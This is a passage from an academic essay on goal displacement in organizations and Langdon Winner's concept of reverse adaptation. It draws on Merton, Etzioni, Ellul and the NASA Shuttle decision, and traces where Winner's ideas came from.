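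The chickens are a poor model for displaced goals, though, because they have not come to value the bell itself. They still want food and wrongly believe that the bell still announces it. Trained incapacity, in this example, is a failure to notice that circumstances have changed, whereas goal displacement is a change in what someone values. Merton conflated the two when he wrote that the rigidities he had described "involve trained incapacity".

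Veblen had kept something like this distinction. He wrote that the trouble with businessmen was perhaps not chiefly their inability to see wider needs, but a habitual and "conventionally righteous disregard" of everything except money. Someone with a righteous disregard, unlike someone with a trained incapacity, may see the wider need and feel entitled to ignore it, which is much closer to an official for whom the rules are absolute. Wais treats the two as aspects of the same thing, since people who look only at money will also stop seeing other things. That may be how they develop, but they respond differently to correction. Officials who have merely failed to notice that a case is unusual should change their minds once somebody points it out.

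### Fairness and fear of blame

Suppose a benefits office accepts applications until noon on Friday. A man arrives at ten past twelve because the office's front door had jammed, and the clerk refuses his form. She understands what happened, so her refusal is not a case of trained incapacity. Goal displacement is only one of several possible explanations for it.

A clerk who refuses late forms may be protecting equal treatment. If clerks accept late forms from people with a good story, they reward skill at telling stories. Merton himself defended such strictness when he noted that people in a bureaucracy react to personal treatment with words like "graft", "favoritism" and "apple-polishing", and he thought this resentment helped hold the organization together. When an office distributes something people have a right to, fairness is arguably one of its ends, not only a means to others. A clerk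 who refuses late forms for the sake of fairness is choosing between two ends, which is not goal displacement.

The jammed door helps distinguish fairness from displacement. Everyone else had until noon to hand in a form, and this man in effect did not, so equal treatment is a reason to accept his. If the clerk believes she has no authority to accept it, a concern for fairness would lead her to ask a supervisor or tell the man how to appeal. A clerk who does neither, and considers the matter closed simply because the deadline has passed, looks much more like the official Merton had in mind.

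She may also be avoiding blame. Perhaps an auditor checks the time stamped on each form, so a late one could earn her a reprimand, while people she wrongly turns away rarely complain. She may think the deadline silly and still enforce it every week. The rule is still a means for her, as high marks are for the student who wants to get into graduate school. Kerr describes a similar conflict in war, where an army wants to win and most soldiers at the front want to get home alive. He argues that whether the soldiers' wish endangers the army's goal depends on the reward system. Soldiers who keep their heads down do so to survive, and have not come to value it for its own sake.

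By Merton's definition, avoiding blame is not goal displacement. This creates a difficulty for his account, because the career incentives he lists as a cause of displacement work at first by making officials careful. He argues that incentives for obedience lead to excessive concern with the rules, which then changes what officials value. Cautious obedience may well become conviction over twenty years, since people often come to believe in what they have to do every day. But the essay is a theoretical argument with a few illustrations, and Merton did not follow any officials over time to see whether this happens. People who already love rules may also be more likely to apply for government jobs.

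Anyone who wants to reform the office should care which explanation is right. If the clerk fears blame, a written assurance that she may accept late forms in such cases will probably solve the problem quickly. If she has come to regard the deadline as sacred, the same assurance will make her uneasy, and she may look for reasons not to use it. Offering officials permission and watching what they do with it is therefore a better test than asking about their motives. Merton thought that people who still see rules this way seldom fully realize how inadequate the rules have become. If he was right, officials' denials prove little, but a critic who counts every denial as a further symptom makes the theory impossible to refute.

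### Etzioni's objection

Perrow observed that goal displacement may be the most widely noted feature of how organizations behave, but he doubted many of the reported cases. He thought some had nothing to do with goals, because the organization had kept a rule it should have changed or chosen a method that never worked well. In others, he thought the researcher had applied an unrealistic standard of performance, and he referred readers to the sociologist Amitai Etzioni on this point.

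Etzioni (1960), in *Two Approaches to Organizational Analysis*, criticized what he called the goal model, the usual practice of judging an organization by how far it reaches its goals. He objected that this practice makes failure almost certain, because goals describe ideals. A hospital may aim for "good care for every patient," but its staff get tired and its budget is limited, and it must spend part of that budget on things other than care, such as recruiting nurses, repairing the roof and keeping donors happy. Anyone who compares the hospital with its charter will find a gap and be tempted to conclude that the hospital has lost sight of its purpose. If every organization fails this test, the test is of little use for judging any one of them.

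Etzioni proposed a system model instead, which he thought was more powerful as theory and avoided certain value judgments. Roughly, the researcher asks how an organization meets all its needs as a working system, rather than scoring it on one declared aim. He distinguished a survival model, which researchers often used, from an effectiveness model, which they rarely used.

Judging an organization by whether it survives can reverse the verdict on whether it has gone wrong. The Townsend organization, an American group that promoted the interests of older people, gradually replaced political action with recreation, and its members came for the company. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which had campaigned against alcohol, won only a brief victory with Prohibition. It did not go back to the broader welfare work that might have brought in new members, and when Perrow described it in the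 1960s it seemed to be dying because it put its principles ahead of growth. If survival is the standard, the Townsend leaders adapted sensibly and the temperance leaders failed. But the Townsend organization clearly gave up its purpose to keep going, and a model that cannot count this as a loss leaves out what Merton and Michels wanted to explain.

The effectiveness model is more promising, but an organization has to be effective at something. When the researcher specifies what that is, they bring a goal back into the analysis, probably a more modest one than the charter's.

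The main reply to Etzioni is that operative goals can also be displaced. Suppose the staff of a measles clinic have given up on ending the disease and simply try to vaccinate as many children as they can with the vaccine they have. They make a rule that only children with appointments get a dose, so that they know how many vials to open and don't waste vaccine. One afternoon six children miss their appointments. A mother in the building asks whether her two children can have leftover doses, which will spoil by evening. The nurse refuses because they have no appointment, and throws the doses away. This is clearly a failure even without comparing the clinic to a lofty ideal. The rule meant to prevent waste has caused it, and the clinic has fallen short of a goal that it could easily have met that afternoon.

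The example also shows that displacement is different from falling short. A clinic that runs out of vaccine fails without displacing any goal, while a clinic whose staff treat the appointment book as an end in itself may do very well for years, as long as everyone turns up. Etzioni's objection therefore applies to studies that infer displacement from a gap between results and official goals. It has less force against Merton, who granted that bureaucracies were generally efficient and looked for problems in cases where following a rule defeats its purpose.

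This reply requires someone to establish what the operative goal is. Supporters of a system approach later argued that goals belong to people, not organizations, and that members and observers will never reach a stable agreement about them. The nurse might say that the goal was an orderly clinic, and that mothers would stop making appointments if they could get a dose by turning up without one. If this is true, she was right to throw the doses away. In *The Study of Organizational Effectiveness* (1972), the sociologist James Price defended the goal approach against its critics, but he also faulted researchers on both sides for lacking general measures of effectiveness. Without such measures, the best evidence about the clinic's goal would be what the staff did next, such as whether they checked if mothers had stopped making appointments, or whether they started a waiting list for leftover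 doses.

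## Winner's reverse adaptation

Merton described officials who cling to the rules of a single office. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner examined what happens to the purposes of everyone who depends on large technical systems, such as power grids, telephone networks, standardized tests and space programs. The book draws on Ellul and several other critics to study the idea that technology has slipped out of human control. Most social scientists who wrote about technology at the time studied new inventions and their side effects. Winner thought they neglected the technology that people had lived with for decades and no longer questioned.

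### The straight line from ends to means

People usually think of tools in terms of what Winner calls the "straight-line notion of means and ends". In this view, someone with an end in mind picks a suitable instrument, usually after comparing a few. They use it in the established way and judge the result by the original end. A farmer who wants to water a field might compare a pump with a ditch, dig the ditch, and check whether the crop grows.

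Winner thought that technical activity rarely follows this line, partly because hardly anyone sees the whole of a large system. A woman who switches on a lamp had no say in where the power station was built or what fuel it burns. She only enjoys the result, and Winner calls this utilization to distinguish it from use. Other people enter in the middle, as working parts of the system. Among them he finds important instances of reverse adaptation, which he defines as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

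Winner's first examples are technical standards that people come to apply to everything. On an assembly line, it makes sense to ask whether the firm is getting the most output for its effort. Winner thought people had begun to ask the same question about leisure, learning and conversation. He mentions the vogue for speed-reading courses, which treat reading as a way to take in the most information per minute. Nietzsche, by contrast, advised readers to go for a walk and ponder what they had read. Speed-reading is a mild example, since someone can speed-read office reports and still linger over a novel in the evening. Reverse adaptation begins when that person applies the same standard to the novel and starts to feel that reading it slowly is a waste of time.

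### How technical standards spread

Winner found two kinds of mechanism in the literature, one of which works inside the personality. Kenneth Keniston, an American psychologist who studied alienated young people, argued that modern society demands very high levels of specialized mental performance, and that families and schools train children for it more and more systematically. The part of the mind that measures things and solves problems then rules the rest, in what Keniston called a "dictatorship of the ego", and play, fantasy and feeling take second place. People need to be quick and accurate at work, and they carry these standards home. Winner thought people might avoid this by making heroic efforts to keep work and the rest of life apart, but he found it hard to see how they could in the long run.

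The other mechanism works through the settings in which people make decisions. Suppose a city council has to close a library and has a table showing the cost per loan at each branch. One councillor knows that lonely pensioners spend their mornings at the most expensive branch. Because the table has no column for that and the council has agreed to decide on the figures, the branch will close even if every councillor cares about the pensioners.

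Winner follows Ellul in explaining how such settings arise. As methods improve, people assume they already know their ends and put their effort into finding the best way to reach them. They still talk about happiness or justice, but they stop working out what either would require. They then use efficiency, a good standard for comparing methods, to decide questions about purposes as well.

Each mechanism would need different evidence. If Keniston was right, people should apply technical standards even where nobody asks them to, much as Merton's officials keep to a rule after it has stopped being useful. Under the other mechanism, the councillors need not have changed, and might vote differently as soon as someone put the pensioners on the agenda. Winner says that the mechanisms reinforce each other. This is plausible, since people who spend years deciding by the figures may come to believe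 in them. But he supports both mechanisms mainly with quotations from other critics, so he does not show how common either is.

### From mobility to the car

When people stop discussing an end, the available means can redefine it. In Winner's clearest example, the desire to move about becomes the desire to own a car. The need to communicate likewise becomes a need for telephone service, and the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket.

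This removes some choices. Someone who wants to get to work can consider a bus, a bicycle or a flat closer to the office, but these options drop out once the goal is to have a car. The new goal also commits people to everything the car or the telephone depends on, such as freeways or a national telephone network. Winner remarks that he votes for all the operations of Consolidated Edison, New York's power company, every time he switches on his electric typewriter.

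A person can undergo reverse adaptation without confusing means and ends. In a suburb with no buses, where the nearest shop is five miles away, a resident who says she needs a car is right. She may dislike driving and value the car only because it gets her to the shop, in which case she has not displaced any goal by Merton's definition. Reverse adaptation is therefore the broader idea, since it also covers ends that have narrowed to fit what is on offer. Her ends narrowed mostly because of other people's decisions about where to put the shops and roads, rather than a change in her own thinking.

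### The test that left out writing

Measurement can reshape ends in the same way. Winner points out that any measurement technique registers some things and excludes others, and that people and institutions have to adapt to it to get a good result, or any result. His example is the College Entrance Examination Board, an American organization whose tests many colleges use in admissions. Its multiple-choice tests could register only what a student could show by filling in squares with a pencil during a four-hour exam.

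According to Winner, it was not unusual for high-school seniors to spend most of their time practising for these tests, and there was concern that basic writing skills were declining simply because the tests did not measure them. He quotes Albert Sims, a vice-president of the board, who told the *New York Times* in 1976 that teachers were saying that if the board did not require writing, "writing won't be valued in the schools".

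This is weak evidence that the tests caused the decline. Sims was reporting the opinions of teachers, who may have found it easier to blame the board than their own schools. In 1974 The Harvard Crimson quoted Richard Moll, head of admissions at Bowdoin College, who thought that many high schools had weakened basic language training by offering non-essential electives. Both explanations could be true, because a school can more safely replace composition with an elective if no important test covers composition.

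The same article gives better support to Winner's point about settings. The previous summer, Bowdoin had led several colleges, including Harvard, in asking the board to restore a writing sample to its tests. The proposal failed because of the cost, since essays need human readers while machines can score pencil marks cheaply. The colleges would have used the results to learn whether applicants could write, but the content of the tests depended on what the testing system could afford.

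Winner's account leaves out how much freedom the colleges still had. Bowdoin still valued writing, and it decided to require a recommendation from each applicant's English teacher. It had also made test scores optional, and 58 percent of the previous year's freshmen had not submitted any. On the whole, those students did slightly better in their first year than their classmates.

By 1988 a panel advising the board wanted to add writing to the SAT, the board's main admissions test. One member told Education Week (1988) that this would send "a very strong message" about the importance of writing, and several educators expected high schools to emphasize it more. They accepted Winner's view that schools teach what the tests measure, and proposed to use this effect for a good purpose. Schools would probably have taught more writing as a result, but mostly the kind students can produce in an exam,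 and they would still have taken their priorities from the test.

### Five patterns in large systems

Winner then moves from individuals and schools to very large enterprises, such as power companies, arms manufacturers and government agencies. Their parts depend on one another and on outside suppliers, customers and laws, so a surprise anywhere can stop the whole operation. Managers therefore plan, and try to control whatever might upset the plan. Eventually they find that other people's purposes can upset it too. A power station, for example, takes years to build and is of little use if the public decides to consume less electricity. Winner imagines the managers solving this by treating ends like any other "input" to the plan.

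He describes five patterns that result, and gives them in roughly this order.

1. Managers control the markets they work in. Winner takes the details from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. A firm can buy its suppliers or its sales outlets, use its size to dictate prices to smaller firms, or sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities in advance.
2. They influence the officials who regulate them. Winner's examples include railroads, oil companies and food producers, but he thought the best ones were public bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, so the pattern does not depend on private profit.
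3. They look for a mission that suits their capabilities once the original one is complete or out of date.
4. They create the needs that they serve, chiefly through advertising and product design.
5. They find or create a crisis that justifies growth. The crisis may be a threat, such as a gap between one country's weapons and another's, or a shortage, such as a lack of fuel.

One objection to Winner's claim about needs is that people have always wanted whatever their society happened to offer, so it is unclear what makes modern wants special. Winner agrees that someone who wants an automatic garage door opener feels a real need. But he argues that the need is not autonomous, because the people who sell the product helped to produce it, and he thinks they now do this more deliberately and skilfully than ever before. He may be right, but he offers no measure of how much of what people want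 is due to advertising.

The crisis may be real, but Winner argues that the managers often have nearly all the information about it, so outsiders can see the shortage but cannot easily ask what caused it or what else might be done. He thought it especially ironic that power companies were spending millions to advertise luxury appliances while warning the public of an energy crisis.

Some of these patterns fit his definition better than others. An oil company that captures its regulator may still want the same thing it wanted before, profit. It has only neutralized a regulator that might have imposed a different end. By contrast, ends do change to suit the means when an agency adopts a new mission because it has the staff for it, or when customers learn to want what a factory already makes.

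Winner says that the patterns are not universal and that the ordinary sequence from ends to means still occurs, sometimes mixed with the reverse. People remain at the wheel, as he puts it, though the relation between driver and car is not always what they expect. He also denies that reverse adaptation is inherently wrong. He argues that it conflicts with the way people normally describe technology, and he expects it to become more important as large systems spread. He suggests that one could test the idea by working out how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending follows the ordinary sequence and how much follows the reverse, but he did not attempt this.

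Winner's denial that anything is inherently wrong with reverse adaptation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. A few pages earlier he explains that, on the theory he is developing, the apparatus of the last two centuries looks "utterly destructive" of much that is good. The two statements are consistent only if reverse adaptation is sometimes harmless, in which case a critic who identifies an example must also show what is bad about it.

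### NASA after the Moon landings

Winner's main example of the search for a mission is NASA. After flying men to the Moon, it proposed a space shuttle, a new kind of short-takeoff aircraft, flights to the planets and colonies in space. Winner thought the basic argument for every project was that the country should not break up the aerospace "team". His general hypothesis is that if people think a system is important to society, and the system needs a new purpose to survive, they will support that purpose regardless of its objective value.

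This resembles goal succession, which Perrow illustrated with the polio charity that turned to other diseases. The charity could have chosen those diseases because many people suffered from them, but in Winner's pattern, managers choose the next goal by looking for something that will keep their existing staff and equipment busy.

The best evidence for this comes from the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, which developed the Saturn rockets for the Moon program. On 9 November 1967, the day the first Saturn V flew, the center's director, Wernher von Braun, learned that he would have to cut 700 jobs. *Between a Rocket and a Hard Place*, a chapter in a history of the center, calls Marshall in this period "a tremendous solution looking for a problem". Von Braun told headquarters that the essential thing was to "plant a new flag" in a new field.

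In 1968 he set up an office called Program Development and referred to its head as his vice president for sales. Its staff listed the center's skills, such as building large, light structures and managing complicated projects, and then looked for customers among scientists. The center's later work ranged from telescopes to solar energy and coal mining. The managers made an inventory of means before they had an end, which is almost exactly the reverse of the straight line.

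According to Heppenheimer's *The Space Shuttle Decision* (1999), NASA's administrator Thomas Paine hoped in 1969 to send people to Mars and to build space stations on the way. He wanted a shuttle almost as an afterthought, to fly cheaply to the stations. Nixon's budget director cut a billion dollars from NASA's request, which ended the Mars plan. In 1970 both houses of Congress came close to stopping the station and the shuttle. NASA shelved the station but kept the shuttle that was meant to serve it. It then won the Air Force's support by promising to design the shuttle for military satellites and to pay for its development.

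Woods (2003) found in *NASA, Post-Apollo and the Rise of the Space Shuttle* that the agency's office for manned flight had announced plans for a reusable launcher in early 1968, more than a year before the first Moon landing. The Shuttle was therefore not simply invented to fill the gap after the landings. But NASA's budget was already shrinking when it announced the plans, so the date does not settle whether its managers wanted cheaper spaceflight or more work.

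The arguments that persuaded the White House are more revealing. In August 1971 the budget office set NASA a spending ceiling that would have ended manned flight. The office's deputy director, Caspar Weinberger, had not realized this until NASA's new administrator, James Fletcher, told him. A week later Weinberger opposed the cuts in a memo to Nixon, quoted at length in the National Space Society's online copy of Heppenheimer's book. He argued that the government was cutting NASA only "because it is cuttable", and that the Shuttle would keep "valuable (and hard-to-employ-elsewhere)" scientists and engineers at work. Nixon wrote in the margin that he agreed.

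That November Fletcher told a White House aide that an early start on the Shuttle would create 8,800 jobs by the end of 1972 and 24,000 a year later. Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman recalled that unemployment in swing states was a very important consideration. When Nixon met Fletcher in January 1972 to approve the project, he agreed that it was a good investment. According to *The Space Shuttle Decision*, he added that the country would have to build it even if it were not, because space flight was here to stay.

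All this supports Winner, but the team was never the only argument for the Shuttle. In his memo, Weinberger also mentioned scientific knowledge, cheaper space travel and his fear that people at home and abroad were starting to think America's best years were over. Nixon liked the idea that ordinary people could fly in the Shuttle. Whether good or bad, these reasons concern what the Shuttle was for.

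In 1971 Nixon's staff also looked for other uses for the aerospace industry, asking government agencies and private firms how its skills might help with domestic problems. They considered proposals for fast trains and for buildings that combined power, heating and waste disposal. Each ran into obstacles that had little to do with engineering, such as union work rules or the thousands of local authorities along a railway line, and by Christmas the staff had endorsed none of them. The existing team could much more easily build another spacecraft, which helps explain how the means limited the choice of ends without anyone intending it.

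NASA's managers got much less than they wanted. Petrovic (1982), in *Design for Decline*, reports that the number of people working on NASA's projects fell from more than 400,000 in 1965 to 124,000 in 1977, by which time its budget had fallen by about half in real terms. Marshall had lost 65 percent of its peak manpower by early 1972. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Moon missions, records that NASA also suspended production of the Saturn V, its only rocket for very large payloads. Winner lists the American supersonic airliner as a similar case, but Congress cancelled it in 1971 even though Nixon fought hard for it.

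Winner could reply that his hypothesis applies only to systems that people consider important to society. But if the only sign of a system's importance is that it keeps its funding, the hypothesis cannot be disproved. The evidence is consistent with a more modest version, that managers of a threatened system will look for a purpose that fits it and some officials outside the system will come to share their view, but others may refuse to fund it.

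Budget officials could refuse partly because they had their own sources of information. NASA's budget chief, William Lilly, ordered everyone in the agency to answer the budget office's questions only through him. Winner describes this kind of control over information in his account of crises. But competing interests within the aerospace industry let outsiders check what NASA told them. Donald Rice, who oversaw NASA's budget, got figures from the Defense Department and from contractors who worried that NASA was leading them into a financial disaster. Pressure from his office had already helped cut the Shuttle's estimated development cost from at least $10 billion to between $5 billion and $6 billion.

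### Learning or reverse adaptation

Marshall's telescopes are harder to judge than its coal-mining projects. Von Braun moved into astronomy because his center needed work, and Marshall went on to help develop the Large Space Telescope, which reached orbit in 1990 as the Hubble Space Telescope. This looks like reverse adaptation by Winner's definition, since the center's managers adjusted their ends to match their means. But it is also a case of people with new means discovering something worth doing, because astronomers have learned a great deal from Hubble.

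Winner gives one hint about how to tell the difference when he says that people now apply technical standards to areas of life where they would previously have rejected them as inappropriate. This does not help much, because learning also changes what people think is appropriate. Before the telephone, talking every day to a sister in another city might have seemed absurd, but people who now do so have not obviously lost anything.

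A more useful test is whether the new end could still give someone a reason to reject the means. Suppose another NASA center could have built a better telescope for less. Someone who wanted to see distant galaxies would have preferred that center, but someone who wanted to keep Marshall open would not. Many scientists doubted Marshall's skills, which suggests that they were judging the means by the end. Von Braun was looking for any new field, so he would probably still have fought for the contract. The telescope can therefore be a case of reverse adaptation for the people who sold it but not for those who wanted to look through it.

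This test does not catch every case. A devoted speed-reader will drop one course for another that teaches him to read faster, so the end of reading more words per minute does count against the means. Yet speed-reading is one of Winner's own examples. The problem seems to be that the reader has given up other reasons for reading without noticing. Winner has a good case if the reader has only stopped considering slow reading, but if he has tried it and decided, after some thought, that it does nothing for him, it is hard to say that technology has corrupted his ends.

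Winner's definition is neutral about whether the new end is better or worse than the old one. This makes it easier to apply, but most of the force of his examples comes from the reader's belief that something valuable has been lost. Someone still has to judge whether what people gave up was worth keeping and whether they had a fair chance to consider it.

### Can a system act?

Winner often writes as though systems had minds. In his account a system may "decide" to control its own ends or create new worlds to conquer. An obvious objection is that only people decide things. In NASA's case, von Braun and his colleagues, not the agency itself, feared for their future.

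Winner anticipates this. He uses "system" to mean a large combination of people and equipment, "with human beings fully present, acting, and thinking", and he attributes the behavior to the whole. A traffic jam can move backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards, though no driver intends it. In the same way, hundreds of officials, contractors and members of Congress might each protect a job or a district, and together keep a program going that none of them would have proposed starting.

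Winner also makes the stronger claim that it matters little who is in charge. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes a passage from the book in which he wants to replace the question "Who governs?" with "What governs?" Marxists would answer that the needs of the system are really the interests of a ruling class. Winner replies that leaders of any class would have to take roughly the same steps to maintain the technology their society depends on.

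Weinberger's change of mind supports Winner's argument. He worked for the office that was cutting NASA's budget, but he began defending NASA soon after learning that the cuts would end manned flight. The Shuttle's final size, however, depended on who made the decision. At a meeting on 3 January 1972, Rice wanted a smaller version and Nixon's science adviser wanted to wait several months. George Shultz, the director of the budget office, chose the full-size version. In the Senate, William Proxmire and William Fulbright thought the money should go elsewhere. If either had been president, NASA might well not have built the Shuttle.

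Talk of systems can also hide responsibility. Winner mentions the Lockheed Aircraft Corporation, which paid millions of dollars in bribes to foreign officials to sell its planes. The pressure to keep a huge factory busy helps explain why its executives were tempted, but they could have refused. Describing the bribes only as the behavior of a system leaves out that choice.

Petrovic gives a direct reason to think leaders matter. She blames much of NASA's decline on executives who never gave it a purpose, or a form of authority, that its scientists and engineers accepted. She contrasts them with the leaders of NASA's predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, who did both and brought it through a crisis that threatened its survival. The comparison is imperfect, because the predecessor was much smaller and never had to find work for an industry built to reach the Moon. But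 if she is right, two research organizations under similar threats fared differently partly because of the people who ran them. That is hard to reconcile with Winner's view that it matters little who the leaders are.

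## Did reverse adaptation come from the sociology of bureaucracy?

Von Braun's search for new work to keep his center busy fits what Michels described, and the person who wants to read ever faster somewhat resembles Merton's officials. Merton's essay appeared 37 years before Winner's book, so a reader might assume that Winner applied an idea about offices to machines.

The assumption could mean that Winner cited the sociologists as his source (citation), that their idea reached him whether or not he said so (transmission), or only that the ideas are alike (resemblance). Each needs different evidence, because writers sometimes borrow without citing and sometimes have the same idea independently.

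### What Winner cited

Winner cites no sociologist of bureaucracy in the 27 notes to his two passages on reverse adaptation, which are in the fifth and sixth chapters of *Autonomous Technology*. Eleven of the notes cite books by Ellul, four cite Galbraith, two cite Keniston and one cites the philosopher Herbert Marcuse. Others cite a newspaper article on college tests, several studies of the arms industry and reports by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's investigators.

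This fits his account of his method. He wrote that he had taken his premises and observations from "an existing body of literature", by which he meant the criticism of technological society, and then tried to extend and refine them. He claimed only the name "reverse adaptation" as his own.

Michels appears once in the notes, in a list of writers on elites that also includes Vilfredo Pareto, Gaetano Mosca and C. Wright Mills. Winner was discussing technocracy, or rule by technical experts, and wanted examples of writers who had asked which group holds power. Michels dealt with that question in his claim about oligarchy. Winner left out the other half of Michels's book, about the party that becomes an end in itself, although it is much closer to reverse adaptation.

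Winner also mentions Merton once, in a note on Weber's argument about Protestantism and capitalism. He recommends Merton's study of science in seventeenth-century England as another view of the question and mentions its useful bibliography. He does not cite the 1940 essay in any of the notes, including those to the last two chapters. Merton isn't in the index either, but the index is unreliable, since it also omits Blau, whom Winner cites, and La Porte, whom he thanks in the preface.

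Winner was familiar with much of the research on organizations, but he did not draw on it when he wrote about ends and means. Three pages after the second passage on reverse adaptation, he cites Blau and Richard Scott, Richard Cyert and James March, and several others to ask whether large organizations really need central control. Elsewhere he cites James Thompson on what makes a technology rational, Etzioni in a discussion of complexity, and the sociologist Harold Wilensky in a discussion of the bombing of North Vietnam.

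Winner could have drawn on Merton without citing him. He admitted in a note that he could not acknowledge everything he had learned from Ellul, Marcuse, Mumford and others, and joked that if he had not seen farther, it was because "there are giants standing on my shoulders". (The joke inverts a remark whose history Merton had traced in a 1965 book, but the remark was famous long before that.) However, Winner carefully acknowledged even small debts, such as one colleague's unpublished research on organizations, another's wording of some criteria, and a third's help in pointing out a passage. So he would probably have named Merton if he had knowingly borrowed from him.

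He might have borrowed from Merton without knowing it. Merton called this obliteration by incorporation, when an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without remembering, or ever learning, who had it first. By the 1970s goal displacement was familiar enough for this to have happened. The notes don't acknowledge Merton as a source, which makes a conscious debt unlikely, but an unconscious one remains possible.

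### What Ellul meant by technique

Winner's main influence was Ellul, whose *The Technological Society* (1954) he read in the 1964 English translation. Winner later recalled that the book led him from conventional political theory to a lifelong interest in technology. If reverse adaptation has a documented source, it is Ellul's theory of technique.

Ellul uses "technique" to mean efficient methods in every field, not only machinery. Assembly lines, advertising campaigns, filing systems and training schedules are all technique. *Technique and Control* points out that bureaucracies are too, so Merton's subject is a small part of Ellul's.

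Jerónimo, Garcia and Mitcham (2013), in *Jacques Ellul and the Technological Society in the 21st Century*, explain the distinction between a technical operation and the technical phenomenon, on which the theory depends. A potter who fires clay as her village always has is carrying out an operation, and her method is specific to that clay and kiln. The phenomenon begins when people detach methods from their settings, compare them by results, and look for the best one in any field.

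Ellul gave modern technique seven characteristics. It is rational, because people adopt a method after analysing its inputs and outputs. It is artificial, because it replaces natural surroundings with human-made ones. It adds to itself, its parts join into a single whole, and it spreads to every country and activity. The remaining two, which Ellul called the automatism of technical choice and the autonomy of technique, matter most to Winner.

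Automatism means that comparing methods determines which one is adopted. Suppose a hospital tries two ways of scheduling operations, and one of them treats more patients with the same staff. The administrators will adopt it and may think that they made a decision. In a passage that Winner quotes at length, Ellul argues that people in this position only record a result, as a machine could. Autonomy means that politics, economics, morality and religion can no longer direct this process from outside.

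Critics have long objected that the theory leaves too little room for human action. *Technique and Control* reports one reviewer's argument that people can withdraw their consent from any social order, as they do in revolutions. Ellul answered that he was describing social forces rather than individuals, and that each person should look for ways to resist. Winner softened the theory by allowing that people still sometimes choose their ends first and then find the means.

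Ellul's last chapter comes closest to Winner's definition. In the American edition of *The Technological Society* (1964), Ellul writes that ends seem to disappear "as a result of the magnitude of the very means at our disposal". He then imagines an optimistic technician who notices the loss and tries to find new ends by technical methods. The technician has to measure human needs, so he leaves out whatever he cannot express in numbers. A person reduced to what remains is, Ellul says, "a fit end for the means he has constructed". Here people reduce the end until the available means can serve it, which is reverse adaptation, though Ellul does not use the term.

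Merton's theory predicts rigidity, because officials who have come to revere a procedure keep it after it has stopped working. Ellul's predicts constant improvement, because technicians value efficiency for its own sake and drop even a procedure that has served them well as soon as a more efficient one appears. Winner's speed-reader, who gives up one course for a faster one, behaves like Ellul's technicians.

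Winner's NASA example is harder to classify. NASA's managers were attached to a particular team and its equipment, and wanted to keep both. They resemble Michels's officials, who loved the organization they had built, more than Ellul's technicians, who should have been willing to scrap it. Winner cited Michels, but only on a different point.

### Merton's foreword to Ellul

One physical object connects Merton with Winner. The translation that Winner read opens with a foreword by Robert K. Merton, dated January 1964.

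Merton also helped get the book into English. According to a statement by the publisher, Alfred A. Knopf, summarized in *Technique and Control*, the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended the French original to the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, an American research institute looking for European works on technology. Knopf then commissioned the translation on the recommendation of the center and Merton. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* adds that the translator, John Wilkinson, had heard of the book from Huxley, then his colleague at the University of California.

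The sociologist Merton, who wrote the foreword, is sometimes confused with Thomas Merton, the American monk and writer, who also read Ellul closely. *Ellul and Merton* is about the monk and describes how Ping Ferry, who had shepherded the translation, was eager to give him the book.

In it, Merton summarizes Ellul in terms very like those of his own 1940 essay. He writes that technique turns ends into means, so that something people once prized in its own right becomes worthwhile only if it helps to achieve something else. "And, conversely," he continues, "technique turns means into ends," and know-how takes on an ultimate value.

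These sentences describe the same two changes as Winner's speed-reading example, in which reading becomes a mere means and speed becomes an end. They are the best starting point for an argument that Merton influenced Winner.

Winner very probably saw Merton's foreword. Several of his notes cite the pages just after it, where Ellul defines technique and defends himself against the charge of pessimism. Merton begins by comparing Ellul with Veblen, Oswald Spengler, Lewis Mumford and Siegfried Giedion. Winner cites all four, including each of the three books that Merton mentions by title. These citations don't show that he found the books through Merton, because almost anybody writing on the subject around 1970 would have read these authors. Winner also recommends a published bibliography of the philosophy of technology, which was a more obvious guide.

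Winner would not have learned much about goal displacement from the foreword, even if he read all of it. Merton doesn't mention officials, rules or his own essay. He presents the reversal of means and ends as Ellul's idea, and says that readers need not agree with Ellul to learn from him. Winner would have met the same idea a few pages later in Wilkinson's introduction, and throughout the book itself. Wilkinson describes means that have become an end "to which we must accommodate ourselves as best we may". This is closer to Winner's definition than Merton's phrase is, because it describes people adjusting to the means.

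The dates also make the foreword a less likely source. When Winner explains how ends become abstract and drop out of discussion, he quotes another of Ellul's books, *The Presence of the Kingdom*, which first appeared in French in 1948, 16 years before Merton's foreword. Merton's 1940 essay is early enough to have influenced Ellul, but that would need separate evidence. The safer reading is that Merton recognized in Ellul something he had already noticed in bureaucracies and described it in terms familiar to him.

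### Berkeley

Winner could also have heard about goal displacement from the people around him. He studied at the University of California at Berkeley, and in his preface he thanks five teachers there, most of them political theorists. The best known is Sheldon Wolin, who read the manuscript in its earliest stages. The lectures Winner remembers were on Thucydides, Aristotle, Hobbes, Locke and Marx.

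Todd La Porte is a more likely channel. Winner says that La Porte's questions about technology and politics gave his work its focus, and that La Porte's interest kept him going when he might have stopped. La Porte edited *Organized Social Complexity* (1975), a collection of essays on how politics and policy can cope with complex organizations, and Winner contributed a chapter on the limits of human understanding. Winner would have heard a good deal about organization theory in that company. But the chapter's title suggests an interest in whether people can understand large systems, rather than whether they change their purposes to suit those systems.

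Berkeley also had sociologists trained by Merton, including Philip Selznick, who had written a well-known study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and power stations. The study would have suited Winner's argument very well, because it dealt with a large technical system and with how an organization's commitments distort its purposes. Winner doesn't cite it, though it is the book one would most expect to find in his notes if he had been drawing on the sociology of bureaucracy, even at second hand.

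In the preface, Winner traces his first inklings of the subject to December 1964, when he heard a student speaker on the steps of Berkeley's Sproul Hall urge the crowd to throw their bodies on the gears of the machine. He writes that Berkeley's leaders had defined the university as a vast mechanism for research, training and social service, and that its philosophy came to exemplify what he calls technological politics. Students who felt that their university had reshaped education to suit its own apparatus could see from experience, without reading sociology, that means can take over ends.

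### An older idea

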